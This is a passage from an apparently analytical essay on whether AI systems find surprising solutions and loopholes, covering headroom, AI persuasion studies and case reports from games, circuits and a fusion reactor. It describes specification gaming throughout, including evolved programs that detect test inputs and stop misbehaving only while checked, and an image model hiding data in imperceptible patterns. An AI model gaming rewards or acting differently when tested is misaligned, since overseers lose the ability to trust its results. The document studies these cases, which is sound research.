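| Share of plans that are loopholes (p) | Chance that a failure ends the attempt (q) | Tries allowed (n) | Chance of finding one |
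|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0 | 10 million | Over 99.99% |
| One in a million | 5% | 10 million | 0.002% |
| 1% | 0 | 100 | 63% |
| 1% | 5% | 100 | 17% |
| 10% | 5% | 100 | 69% |

These inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact values. When failures have serious consequences, they almost rule out blind search, but they hinder a system much less if it already has a good idea of where to look.

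The main reply to the objection is that knowledge can replace trials. For example, Deep Blue could look at 200 million positions per second and Kasparov could look at two or three, yet by his account they competed equally. He attributes this to the human ability to find useful patterns in a lifetime of experience. A general system with a lot of knowledge could make up for having few trials in the same way.

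It could also test plans by reasoning about them, or in a simulator it wrote, and discard the bad ones before trying any in the real world. Suppose it starts with the same 100 candidate plans, keeps every loophole and discards nine in ten of the others. With the same 5% risk per real failure, its chance of success rises from 17% to 52%.

But a plan that works in an imperfect model may work only because of an error in the model, and would then fail in reality. The most surprising plans are probably the most likely to fail this way, since they are furthest from anything the model was checked against.

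The consequences of failure also vary widely. A coding agent whose program fails a test can usually edit the program and run it again, so q is close to zero. A system that manages a client's savings may lose the client after one bad month. The objection is therefore much stronger for factories, hospitals and investment than for software, and stronger for plans that set off an alarm than for plans that look like ordinary work.

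Running many copies helps only if their failures are separate. If ten copies each had an independent 17% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 84%. The extra copies would help far less if the first serious failure made the operator shut down all ten.

### People have already taken the easy gains

Large numbers of people have strong reasons to look for cheaper ways to make things and for gaps in the tax code, so whatever they haven't found is probably hard to find. The efficient-market hypothesis applies similar reasoning to finance. It holds that market prices already reflect the available information, because someone would already have taken any easy profit.

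*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a superhuman AI's advice on making paperclips probably wouldn't be "unrecognizable magic", because people already understand fairly well how to bring in metal ore, rearrange its atoms into paperclips and send them out. It compares this with the shape of the Earth. Greek philosophers had roughly the right concept when they thought the Earth was a sphere, and Newton later modelled it as an ellipsoid. Superhuman chess programs, too, mostly use concepts that human experts know.

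Institutions also react when someone finds a gap in their rules. A tax authority can close a scheme, and a casino can ban a card counter. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers on AGI for treating it as a universal solvent that will dissolve the impurities of human institutions, and for describing those institutions in a highly stylised way. A plan that would beat a stylised tax office might fail against a real one, which employs people to look for such schemes.

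Economics has a well-known reply to the strongest version of this view. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices cannot reflect all information if gathering it costs money, because nobody would then earn anything by gathering it. Some gains must therefore remain, and they will tend to be those that cost more to find than they are worth. If an AI can search more cheaply than a person, some of those gains become worth finding.

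Go is another counterexample, since AlphaGo Zero replaced corner patterns that people had every incentive to improve.

The paperclip argument is mostly about whether people would recognise a solution once they saw it, not whether they would have thought of it. Professional Go players hadn't expected Move 37, but they understood it well enough to adopt it. Similarly, a plan that used familiar chemistry to halve the cost of making paperclips would surprise a factory owner, even if an engineer could follow every step.

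More basically, people can only patch what they have noticed. Volkswagen sold cars with its test-detecting software from the 2009 model year, and American regulators didn't expose it until September 2015. Some flaws in widely used software have gone unnoticed for even longer.

How quickly institutions patch loopholes matters as much as whether they patch them. On average, the number of known but unpatched loopholes equals the rate at which agents find them times how long each stays open. If agents find one a month and an institution takes six months to close each, about six are open at any time. If better search raises the rate to one a day, the number rises to about 180, unless the institution also gets faster, which it might by using AI itself. But a parliament cannot change a law as quickly as a company can update an app, so the objection that loopholes get patched is probably weakest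 for the institutions whose rules take longest to change.

### Many tasks have little headroom

Headroom is the distance between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. If it is small, no plan, however strange, can do much better than people already do. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into computational limits, as in chess, intrinsic limits, as in writing, and knowledge limits, as in medical research, and argues that most tasks aren't like chess. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines dramatically outperform people at chess, and attribute this to human limits such as speed. But they think many other areas have a high "irreducible error", which nobody can avoid because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to that limit.

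They describe their essay as an account of the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it, but they tried to make predictions that would reveal whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. Two of these predictions are about headroom. The first is that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They say this applies particularly to teams, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. The second makes the same claim about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls these predictions baseless and says that both are already being falsified, but the evidence from 2026 is less clear.

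#### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. They chose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

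| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row shows the AI's lead over the coached debaters in their own experiment. Measured in the same way, the lead before coaching was 6.0 points. The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant. Across the first two experiments, the highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

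So the best people were not close to the limit in this type of persuasion. The reason seems to be speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. This partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that machines win where human speed is the constraint, but they seem to have underestimated how much text-based persuasion resembles chess in this way.

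But people give up nothing when they change their opinion about policy, so these experiments don't test the prediction about self-interest. The fourth comes closer because it let people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

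Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted this type of test in advance. An earlier study let people give up a £20 bonus to charity, and they pointed out that people often donate voluntarily, so such tests may reveal little about persuading anyone to do something dangerous. A donation of up to £1 is even weaker evidence. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also cites suicides linked to chatbots, which are relevant to self-interest but don't show that an AI is more persuasive than a trained person. This evidence therefore doesn't refute the prediction, although the underlying idea that skilled people are already near the limit of persuasion looks less plausible than it did in 2025.

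The effects also faded. Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About 4.5 months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The AI did not find an unexpected solution of the kind narrow agents find in games. The researchers told it to persuade people by giving them information, a strategy that earlier work had found effective. It used this known method faster than a person could, which is evidence that there is room to outperform people, but not that the AI can devise new methods.

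#### Forecasting

*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares forecasters on a rough scale where an average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. The best AI system scores about 30, professional forecasters about 35, and the best human team somewhere between 40 and 50, though some of these figures are guesses, by the essay's own account. If they are about right, AI is close to trained forecasters but hasn't passed them, so the prediction has not been refuted. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, but matching them would not refute the prediction. An AI winning one of the seasonal cups run by Metaculus, a forecasting site, would refute it only if the field included strong human teams with tools and the result held up over several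 seasons.

Daniel Reeves argues that there is little left to gain from better prediction. A 2010 study he coauthored found that prediction markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models for American football games, and 6% smaller for film revenues. If the combined judgement of many people with money at stake improves so little on a simple model, the remaining error may be chance.

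The essay replies that sports leagues work hard to make results unpredictable, using salary caps and draft systems to keep teams equal. It compares Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). In the sports data, the markets' score was 0.04 better than that of guessing 50% for every game. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professional forecasters beat the same guess by 0.13, about three times as much.

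The essay uses three analogies with past improvements, including the progress of chess programs since they overtook people, to estimate how much further an AI could go. They give maximum scores of 56, 65 and 85. If a prediction market gave a 50% chance to something that later happened, AIs with these scores would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction does not define "meaningfully", so people could disagree about whether a four-point gain had proved it wrong.

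#### Chaos, and how hard it is to judge headroom

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow so fast that long-range prediction becomes impossible in practice. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, used pinball to illustrate this in 2023. If uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, an error the width of an atom grows to about two centimetres after 12 bounces. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the prediction depends on details too small to measure.

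But an agent can sometimes get what it wants from a chaotic process without predicting it. A good pinball player traps the ball on a flipper and aims again, which removes much of the accumulated uncertainty. Chaos rules out plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions, and favours plans that the agent keeps correcting as it goes.

It is also hard to tell an irreducible limit from a merely human one. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of protein structure prediction, where people had plateaued at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* makes fun of a chess player called Mr. Humman, who is sure that nobody can be much better than players at his level. He reasons that many of the most important lessons come early, so a rival who has played three times as many games would not have three-to-one odds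 of beating him. But in real chess, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay, a one-pawn handicap was once enough to give people back the lead over computers, and computers can now win with a handicap of about 2.4 pawns.

These examples are somewhat selective, since people remember the tasks where AI far surpassed them. Tic-tac-toe, for example, leaves no room to improve on good human play. But experts on a task are not well placed to judge how much room for improvement it leaves, and the only reliable way to find out is for something to outperform them.

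### Which surprises the objections rule out

The real world has no simulator bugs, so a system can't use tricks that break the laws of physics, but it could still exploit human software or judgement. If Pinker's argument is right, it rules out specification gaming by a system that can do better. It doesn't rule out valid novel solutions, because a system that understands exactly what people want can still find a way to provide it that they hadn't thought of.

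The other objections are only reasons to expect fewer, smaller or shorter-lived surprises. Costly trials make surprises rarer, mostly outside software. Competition removes the easy ones in advance, and patching means the rest don't last as long. Where little improvement is possible, a valid solution can't gain much, but gaming isn't limited in the same way. For example, a forecasting system that already predicts as well as possible could still raise its score by choosing easier questions.

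## Case reports from games and simulators

The oldest evidence about unexpected solutions comes from researchers' stories about their own programs. Most went unpublished for years, because researchers usually fix the bug that a program exploits and rerun the experiment. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of these stories from digital evolution, a method that copies candidate solutions with random changes and lets the highest scorers produce the most offspring. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could travel over land, and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over instead of growing legs, and some added a somersault to keep moving. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

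Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind keeps a public list of specification gaming cases, which had about 60 entries when Krakovna and colleagues described it in April 2020. *AI Finds A Way*, which Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026 as a sequel to the 2018 paper, covers machine learning in general and contains 26 accounts, 16 of them new. Krakovna and two organisers of the 2018 paper, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, helped write the sequel, so these collections are not independent of one another.

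### Strategies that experts adopted

Move 37 surprised AlphaGo's builders as well as its opponent. Marc Lanctot, who worked on the program, watched the match from DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the moves. Baker paused at Move 37 and said he wouldn't expect it in a human game. The group spent the next hour or two guessing at AlphaGo's plan.

Winning the game is weak evidence that this one move was good, since strong players also win games in which they blunder. Professionals later adopted the idea, which is better evidence. Lanctot also cites a 2023 paper that found human Go players have improved because of creative moves by superhuman programs, though that result isn't specific to Move 37.

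Libratus, a poker program built by Noam Brown and colleagues, beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. With $100 in the pot, a professional would usually bet between $25 and $100, or occasionally perhaps $150. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Brown recalls players with the second-best possible hand spending five minutes trying to decide whether the program was bluffing.

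A simplified calculation shows why such a bet is hard to answer. Suppose the pot holds P, and on the last round the program bets B with either the best possible hand or nothing. An opponent who calls risks B to win P + B, so calling breaks even when the chance of a bluff is:

B / (P + 2B)

If the program bets $100 into a $100 pot, one in three of its bets can be bluffs without giving the opponent a reason to call. If it bets $10,000, 49.8% can be bluffs, and a wrong call costs the opponent 100 times the original pot. But the program has to mix its strong hands and bluffs in about the right proportion, because if it bluffs too often, the opponent profits by always calling.

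Every evening, Brown's team gave the professionals a log of all the hands Libratus had held that day, whereas poker players normally see perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. The professionals still lost, so the strategy did not depend on secrecy. Brown says overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

The professionals already knew that a player could bet far more than the pot, but they had ignored the option because they associated it with bad players who go all in for no reason. A known solution can therefore be unexpected if experts have dismissed it.

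Something similar happened in Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and war in Europe. Meta's program Diplodocus played a version in which players can't talk to each other. As Germany, traditionally a land power, it often opened by building a navy, which left its border with France weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop another of Meta's Diplomacy programs, says the opening worked extremely well and that he could probably raise his own average by copying it. He still doesn't play it in full, because he hates the thought of losing a game he would otherwise do well in. Diplodocus maximised its average result, while experienced players also try to avoid disasters. Designers who want an agent to avoid disasters too, but leave this out of its objective, are likely to be surprised in the same way.

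### Scores that pay for the same thing twice

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress around it. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company assumed that players with high scores would also finish the race, so it used the game to measure how well its agents learned racing games. One agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

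Krakovna and colleagues describe these points as a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps that helps an agent learn. But the points were the game's own score, which OpenAI mistakenly adopted without checking what behavior it rewarded. Dharna and colleagues add that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been somewhere else or the course had no lagoon. Rewarding a player for collecting items along a path is sensible only if the items don't reappear. A reviewer who read only the scoring rule could easily have missed the problem.

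OpenAI suggested several remedies at the time. An agent that learned from human demonstrations would finish the boat race, because nearly all people try to. An agent that had trained on many similar games might infer that the goal of a race is to finish. Language models learn from people in roughly these ways, so the boat agent's circling in the lagoon is weak evidence about what they would do.

A similar case occurred in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles based on the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit, and the agents have to coordinate to win. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues rewarded the agents for reducing enemy units' hit points or shields, to give them feedback before they were good enough to win. One of the game's three races, the Protoss, has shields that regrow. The agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have destroyed,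 wait for their shields to recover, and shoot the shields down again.

Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, and an agent earns one point of reward for each point of damage. Destroying the enemy at once earns 150 points, but letting the shield regrow nine times first, and breaking it each time, earns 600. The designers presumably thought of damage as a step towards victory, but their rule gave the agent more reward for delaying the kill.

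### Gaps in the environment

An agent can also pursue the right objective by a route its designers thought they had closed. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with blocks, ramps and movable walls. Hiders earned reward for staying hidden and seekers for finding them, and the hiders got a head start. In the first version the playground had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it.

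The teams then began to invent the strategies the researchers had hoped for. Hiders blocked the doorways of their rooms with boxes and locked them in place. Seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Later the seekers moved a box next to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, jumped onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. A person standing on a box can't move it by trying to walk, but the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. The hiders also found a bug that sent a ramp through the wall, out of the seekers' reach, if they pushed it into a corner at the right angle.

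The researchers welcomed the barricades but considered the surfing an exploit because they knew how boxes behave outside the simulator. The agents had no information that would let them make that distinction.

In other StarCraft experiments, which didn't use the intermediate rewards for damage, the agents' results kept improving. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the training software controlled them. This handed the units back to StarCraft's built-in AI, which was fairly good at the game and won battles for the agents. The team changed the boundary rules to prevent this.

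Here the score measured victory, which was what the designers wanted, but they had assumed that any victory would be the agents' own work. Dharna and colleagues admit that the line between a flawed score and a flawed environment is fuzzy. They would have classed this case as a flawed score if the team had fixed it by penalising agents when the built-in AI took over.

### A judge with only one view

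A natural response to flawed scores is to let a person judge the results. This can fail, as it did with the simulated claw that hovered between the camera and the object, mentioned earlier as a trick that might work outside a simulator. The agent began by moving at random. From time to time, a person watched two short clips of its behaviour and chose the one that looked closer to grasping the object. The agent learned from these choices.

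This procedure rewards whatever looks like a grasp from the camera's position. Hovering in front of the object is easier than grasping it, because it only requires being in the right place and not fine control of the fingers. The agent didn't need any idea of what the people judging it believed, because it only had to repeat movements they had picked. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, without changing the learning method.

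### A trick that worked only inside a model

One case supports doubts that such solutions carry over to reality. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to play part of the shooting game Doom without letting it practise in the game itself. The player must survive as long as possible while monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs. A round lasts at most 2,100 time steps, or about a minute, and the task counts as solved if the player survives an average of more than 750 steps over 100 rounds.

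The researchers first recorded 10,000 rounds of random play. From these, one neural network learned to compress each picture into a short list of numbers, and another learned to predict the next list and whether the player was about to die. Together, the two networks formed a simulator in which a small controller with 1,088 adjustable numbers could practise.

In early experiments with a learned simulator of Doom, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting during some rounds. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that made the fireball vanish, which is impossible in the real game. The simulator only approximated Doom, and the controller had found movements that led to situations where the simulator's predictions were wrong. The controller also had access to the simulator's internal state, which a player of the real game never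 sees.

The researchers reduced the problem by making the simulator less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. At a low temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired, so a controller usually survived a perfect 2,100 steps in the simulator but then did worse than random play in the real game. At a higher temperature, fireballs moved erratically and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. A controller trained at this higher temperature survived about 900 steps in the simulator and about 1,100 in the real game, well above the 750 it needed.

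The strange solution failed outside the model, but ordinary dodging transferred to the game. This is an example of the problem with rehearsing plans in an imperfect simulator. However, both the model and the game are software, so even the successful transfer does not show that a skill would transfer to the physical world.

### The same tricks under different methods

Dharna and colleagues point out that similar tricks recur under different algorithms, and argue that the surprises are therefore not quirks of single algorithms that better ones might remove. Decades after Sims's creatures fell over to gain speed, reinforcement learning produced closely related body shapes in a two-dimensional simulator. An evolutionary method found a way for a six-legged robot to move quickly upside down, without using its feet. Sumeet Batra and colleagues later saw something similar in a simulated humanoid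 trained with reinforcement learning. They had removed the rule that ended a trial when the robot fell, and were looking for gaits with every possible amount of foot contact. They assumed that zero contact was impossible, but the robot dropped to the ground and slid on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air.

This suggests that the loophole comes more from the task than from the algorithm. But the evidence is narrow, because walking robots in simulators share much of their physics and scoring. Evolution and reinforcement learning are also similar, since both try many variations and keep what scores well.

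CycleGAN, an image program that learns to convert pictures from one style to another and back, is a useful case because it doesn't learn by trial and error. Casey Chu and colleagues had it turn aerial photographs into street maps and then reconstruct the photographs from the maps. A map contains much less detail than a photograph, so the reconstructions should have lost detail, but they were suspiciously accurate. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared, although the same spot on the map looked plain grey. The program had learned to hide the details of the photograph in the map, as a faint pattern that people can't see. Its training rewarded accurate reconstruction, and hiding the details was one way to achieve that.

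### What the collections leave out

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and wrote directly to some researchers who had already told them such a story. They do not report how many submissions they received. Krakovna's list includes only examples of specification gaming, so it can't be used to estimate how often an unexpected solution is a good one. None of the three collections gives the number of projects in which nothing surprising happened.

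Without knowing how many projects there were, we can't tell how often surprises occur. Suppose collectors hear about one surprise in ten, so that 26 stories represent 260 surprises. That would mean about a quarter of projects had a surprise if there were 1,000 projects, but only about one in 400 if there were 100,000.

Other biases lead people to undercount surprises or underrate them. Researchers often treat a surprise as a nuisance and never write it up. Others may not notice it. The StarCraft team would have missed theirs if they had looked only at the rising scores. Lehman and colleagues also warn of hindsight, since readers who know the explanation will tend to think they could have predicted the result.

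The newer collection, by Dharna and colleagues, mostly leaves out staged tests in which researchers try to provoke bad behaviour. Nearly all its cases arose while people were working on something else, so they are better evidence of what happens in the ordinary course of research. They may not represent ordinary use, though, because prototypes have new, untested scoring rules and probably contain more loopholes than a product that has been in service for years.

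Some repairs are also easier than others. A program playing Pokémon Red, which earned reward for seeing new screens, stayed in the first town because the moving flowers and water counted as new. Its developer, Peter Whidden, solved this by raising the threshold for novelty. Charles Ofria needed several attempts to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying when they received them. He changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment. The programs then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some passed the test and copied faster afterwards. Finally, he tracked copying rates along each family line and removed any program that would have outpaced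 its ancestors.

In another project, physicists wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at a single point. After the physicists corrected their model, the search found another impossible arrangement, and the physicists ended the collaboration. An easy repair is reassuring only if someone notices the problem before it does harm. In a game or simulation, noticing it late does very little harm.

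Whether a trick could work outside a simulator depends on what made it possible.

| Case | What made it possible | Could the same gap exist in the real world? |
|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | More possible games than people can explore | Yes, wherever there are too many options to check |
| Libratus's overbets | Experts had dismissed an option | Yes, and the opponents were real people |
| CoastRunners and the StarCraft shields | A score that pays again for something that renews itself | Yes, for example if a firm earns a fee for each repeat repair |
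| Surfing on boxes | An error in simulated physics | No |
| Leaving the StarCraft battlefield | A backup controller whose wins counted as the agents' own | Yes, if a system can hand hard cases to a person and take the credit |
| The hovering claw | A judge who could not see depth | Yes |
| Vanishing fireballs | Errors in a learned model | Only as a plan that fails when the agent tries it |

Most of these gaps have counterparts in ordinary life. But nearly all these agents could easily practice many times, so their results don't show that an agent would find the counterparts. The evolved radio and the fusion-reactor controller, both in the 2026 collection, are better evidence because they involve physical equipment.

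Game agents provide even less support for the inference to general systems, because they had no knowledge of what people wanted and so can't test Pinker's argument. Dharna and colleagues think that broad knowledge makes the problem worse. They cite agents in NetHack and Minecraft that had learned from language models or human play and still found loopholes. Testing their claim requires systems that could have recognised a loophole as a loophole.

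## Narrow systems at work on hardware, reactors and markets

A narrow program working on a real circuit, reactor or market has no simulator bugs to exploit, and its solutions have to obey physics or hold up against real competitors. Experiments since the 1990s have still produced surprises, although some solutions worked only in the room where the program found them.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

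*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a search that ran on a real field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, used a corner of 100 cells to search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

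An engineer would normally time the waves against a clock, or with resistors and capacitors outside the chip, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell responds within five billionths of a second, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts at least 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each of which specified a circuit. A computer loaded each circuit onto the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. An evolutionary algorithm then produced each new generation from the high scorers. Thompson adjusted the score in advance so that circuits that merely copied the input to the output would earn nothing. Otherwise, small measurement effects would have given these circuits some credit, and the search would have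 got stuck on them.

None of the first 50 circuits showed any ability at the task. After about 4,100 generations, the best one seemed to do it perfectly. Along the way, the output took shapes that Thompson says would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Logic gates are groups of transistors that engineers intend to run fully on or off. The search had no information about this, so it also used the voltages in between.

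Thompson then tried fixing cells at constant values, keeping each change that did no harm, and found that the circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse, in one case severely. He suggested they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

He had dropped the usual restrictions on circuit design so that the search could use the chip's physics. He therefore expected something odd, but he could not have drawn this circuit in advance. A designer who assumed that cells affect each other only through their wires would have been wrong about the chip itself, and no software bug was involved.

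The experiment also shows that blind search can be practical outside a simulator when tests are quick and failures do no damage. Testing fifty circuits over 5,000 generations required about 250,000 tests, which took two to three weeks at five seconds each. No configuration could damage the chip, so a failed test wasted only five seconds. In the earlier formula, q, the chance that a failure ends the attempt, is therefore practically zero.

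The circuit was less dependable than a conventional one. It worked across the 10°C range it was exposed to during the search, but made occasional errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the final population to a different part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the population was nearly perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

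### An oscillator that turned into a radio

A few years later, Paul Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave on its own. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the results. The search could connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. Engineers usually set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, so Layzell left capacitors out.

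Randomly connected transistors rarely oscillate, and the search made no progress in early trials. Layzell therefore added a reward for any strong output, even noise, to give the search a starting point. The rest of the score depended on how steady the frequency was and how close it was to the target. The equipment took 20 readings of each circuit, 0.1 milliseconds apart, so each test covered only 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles of the desired wave.

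Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were using the circuit board's copper tracks as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The signal was apparently steady enough for 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

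This is specification gaming, and its cause resembles that of the StarCraft shields, where a reward for an intermediate step also rewarded something useless. But this solution relied on radio waves, which a simulator would have lacked unless someone had thought to add them. Bird and Layzell argue that every simulation has this limit, because whoever writes it decides in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect the system. They think only a physical system can come to sense something its designers never considered. They knew of just one earlier device that had done so, an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958.

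In earlier experiments, some circuits also relied on the oscilloscope Layzell was using to measure them, because it gave current a path to ground, and they failed when he unplugged it. Other oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Even the good oscillators were hard to reproduce. Swapping their transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%, and a simulation of the circuit that included the expected stray capacitance did not oscillate at all.

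So the physical world contained more usable effects than anyone had listed, but many were useful only in that laboratory. A circuit that amplifies emissions from a nearby computer would presumably lose its signal in an empty room. Bird and Layzell don't say how many of the ten unsuccessful runs produced radios, so the experiment doesn't show how often such solutions arise.

### The fusion controller's borrowed coils

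A search can safely try thousands of bad designs on a laboratory bench, but not on a fusion reactor. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold hot plasma away from its walls. Without constant control, the plasma touches the walls, loses its energy and can cause damage. Engineers at EPFL's Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne had spent years developing controllers for their tokamak.

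In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced the usual collection of controllers with a single neural network that read about 90 sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The network learned in a simulator, where its reward depended on how closely the plasma matched targets such as shape, position and current. Training usually took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running at once. The researchers then ran the network on the real machine without retuning it. In a basic test, its typical error in the plasma's outline was 0.75 cm, against a goal of 2 cm.

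The researchers needed a simulator because real trials were scarce. Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead the project at DeepMind, told the reinforcement-learning podcast TalkRL that the team might get three or four attempts a day and then wait a week for more. He worried that the network would find a solution that worked only because the simulator was wrong, as the Doom agent did with its vanishing fireballs. Degrave and colleagues used penalties and early stops to keep the network away from conditions in which they knew the simulator was inaccurate.

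The first successful controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which some of the EPFL physicists had thought impossible. According to Riedmiller, it did so partly with coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Human engineers would have avoided those coils for that reason, but the DeepMind team hadn't known about the strain, so nothing in the controller's training discouraged using them. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new, and asked the team not to use it again in case something broke. The team added a constraint, and the network found another way to control the plasma.

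This case falls between a valid novel solution and specification gaming. The plasma was stable, and Riedmiller says the experiment taught the physicists something about their machine, but they would not accept a method that might break it. His account is a recollection without measurements of the strain, so it doesn't show how close the machine came to damage.

The tokamak case does show a weakness in testing plans before using them. The Doom simulator offered a false benefit, which the real game exposed, but the tokamak's training left out strain on the hardware. A real trial that measured only the plasma would have counted as a complete success, and the strain would have gone unnoticed until a part failed. The engineers caught it because they knew what each coil was for.

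Degrave and colleagues report some milder examples. When they trained a network to maintain only the plasma's position and current, it made the plasma less elongated, which removed an instability even though the objective didn't require this. Physicists already knew that elongated plasmas are harder to control, so the solution was probably a familiar one. But a user who wanted an elongated plasma and forgot to specify it would not get one. Networks also used two types of coil together to drive the plasma's current, whereas conventional controllers usually keep the coils' roles separate.

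### Designs that left the simulator intact

Some searches find a design in software that people can then build. In 2006 NASA's Space Technology 5 mission launched three small satellites carrying antennas that an evolutionary search had designed. The antennas look like bent paperclips, and few engineers would have drawn one by hand. The search scored candidates in an antenna simulator, and engineers built and tested the chosen design before it flew. Designers accepted the odd shape because they could measure what they needed from it. Dharna and colleagues cite the antennas among several surprising physical products of evolutionary search.

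Mario Krenn's search for quantum-optics experiments surprised its designer more. In March 2014, Krenn wanted arrangements of laboratory equipment that would produce more complex entanglement among photons, the particles of light. Measurements on entangled particles are linked in ways that ordinary physics cannot explain. Krenn wrote a simulator of what each piece of equipment does to light, and a program that assembled pieces at random and calculated the result. When an arrangement produced something useful, the program added it to its list of parts for use as a single piece in later attempts.

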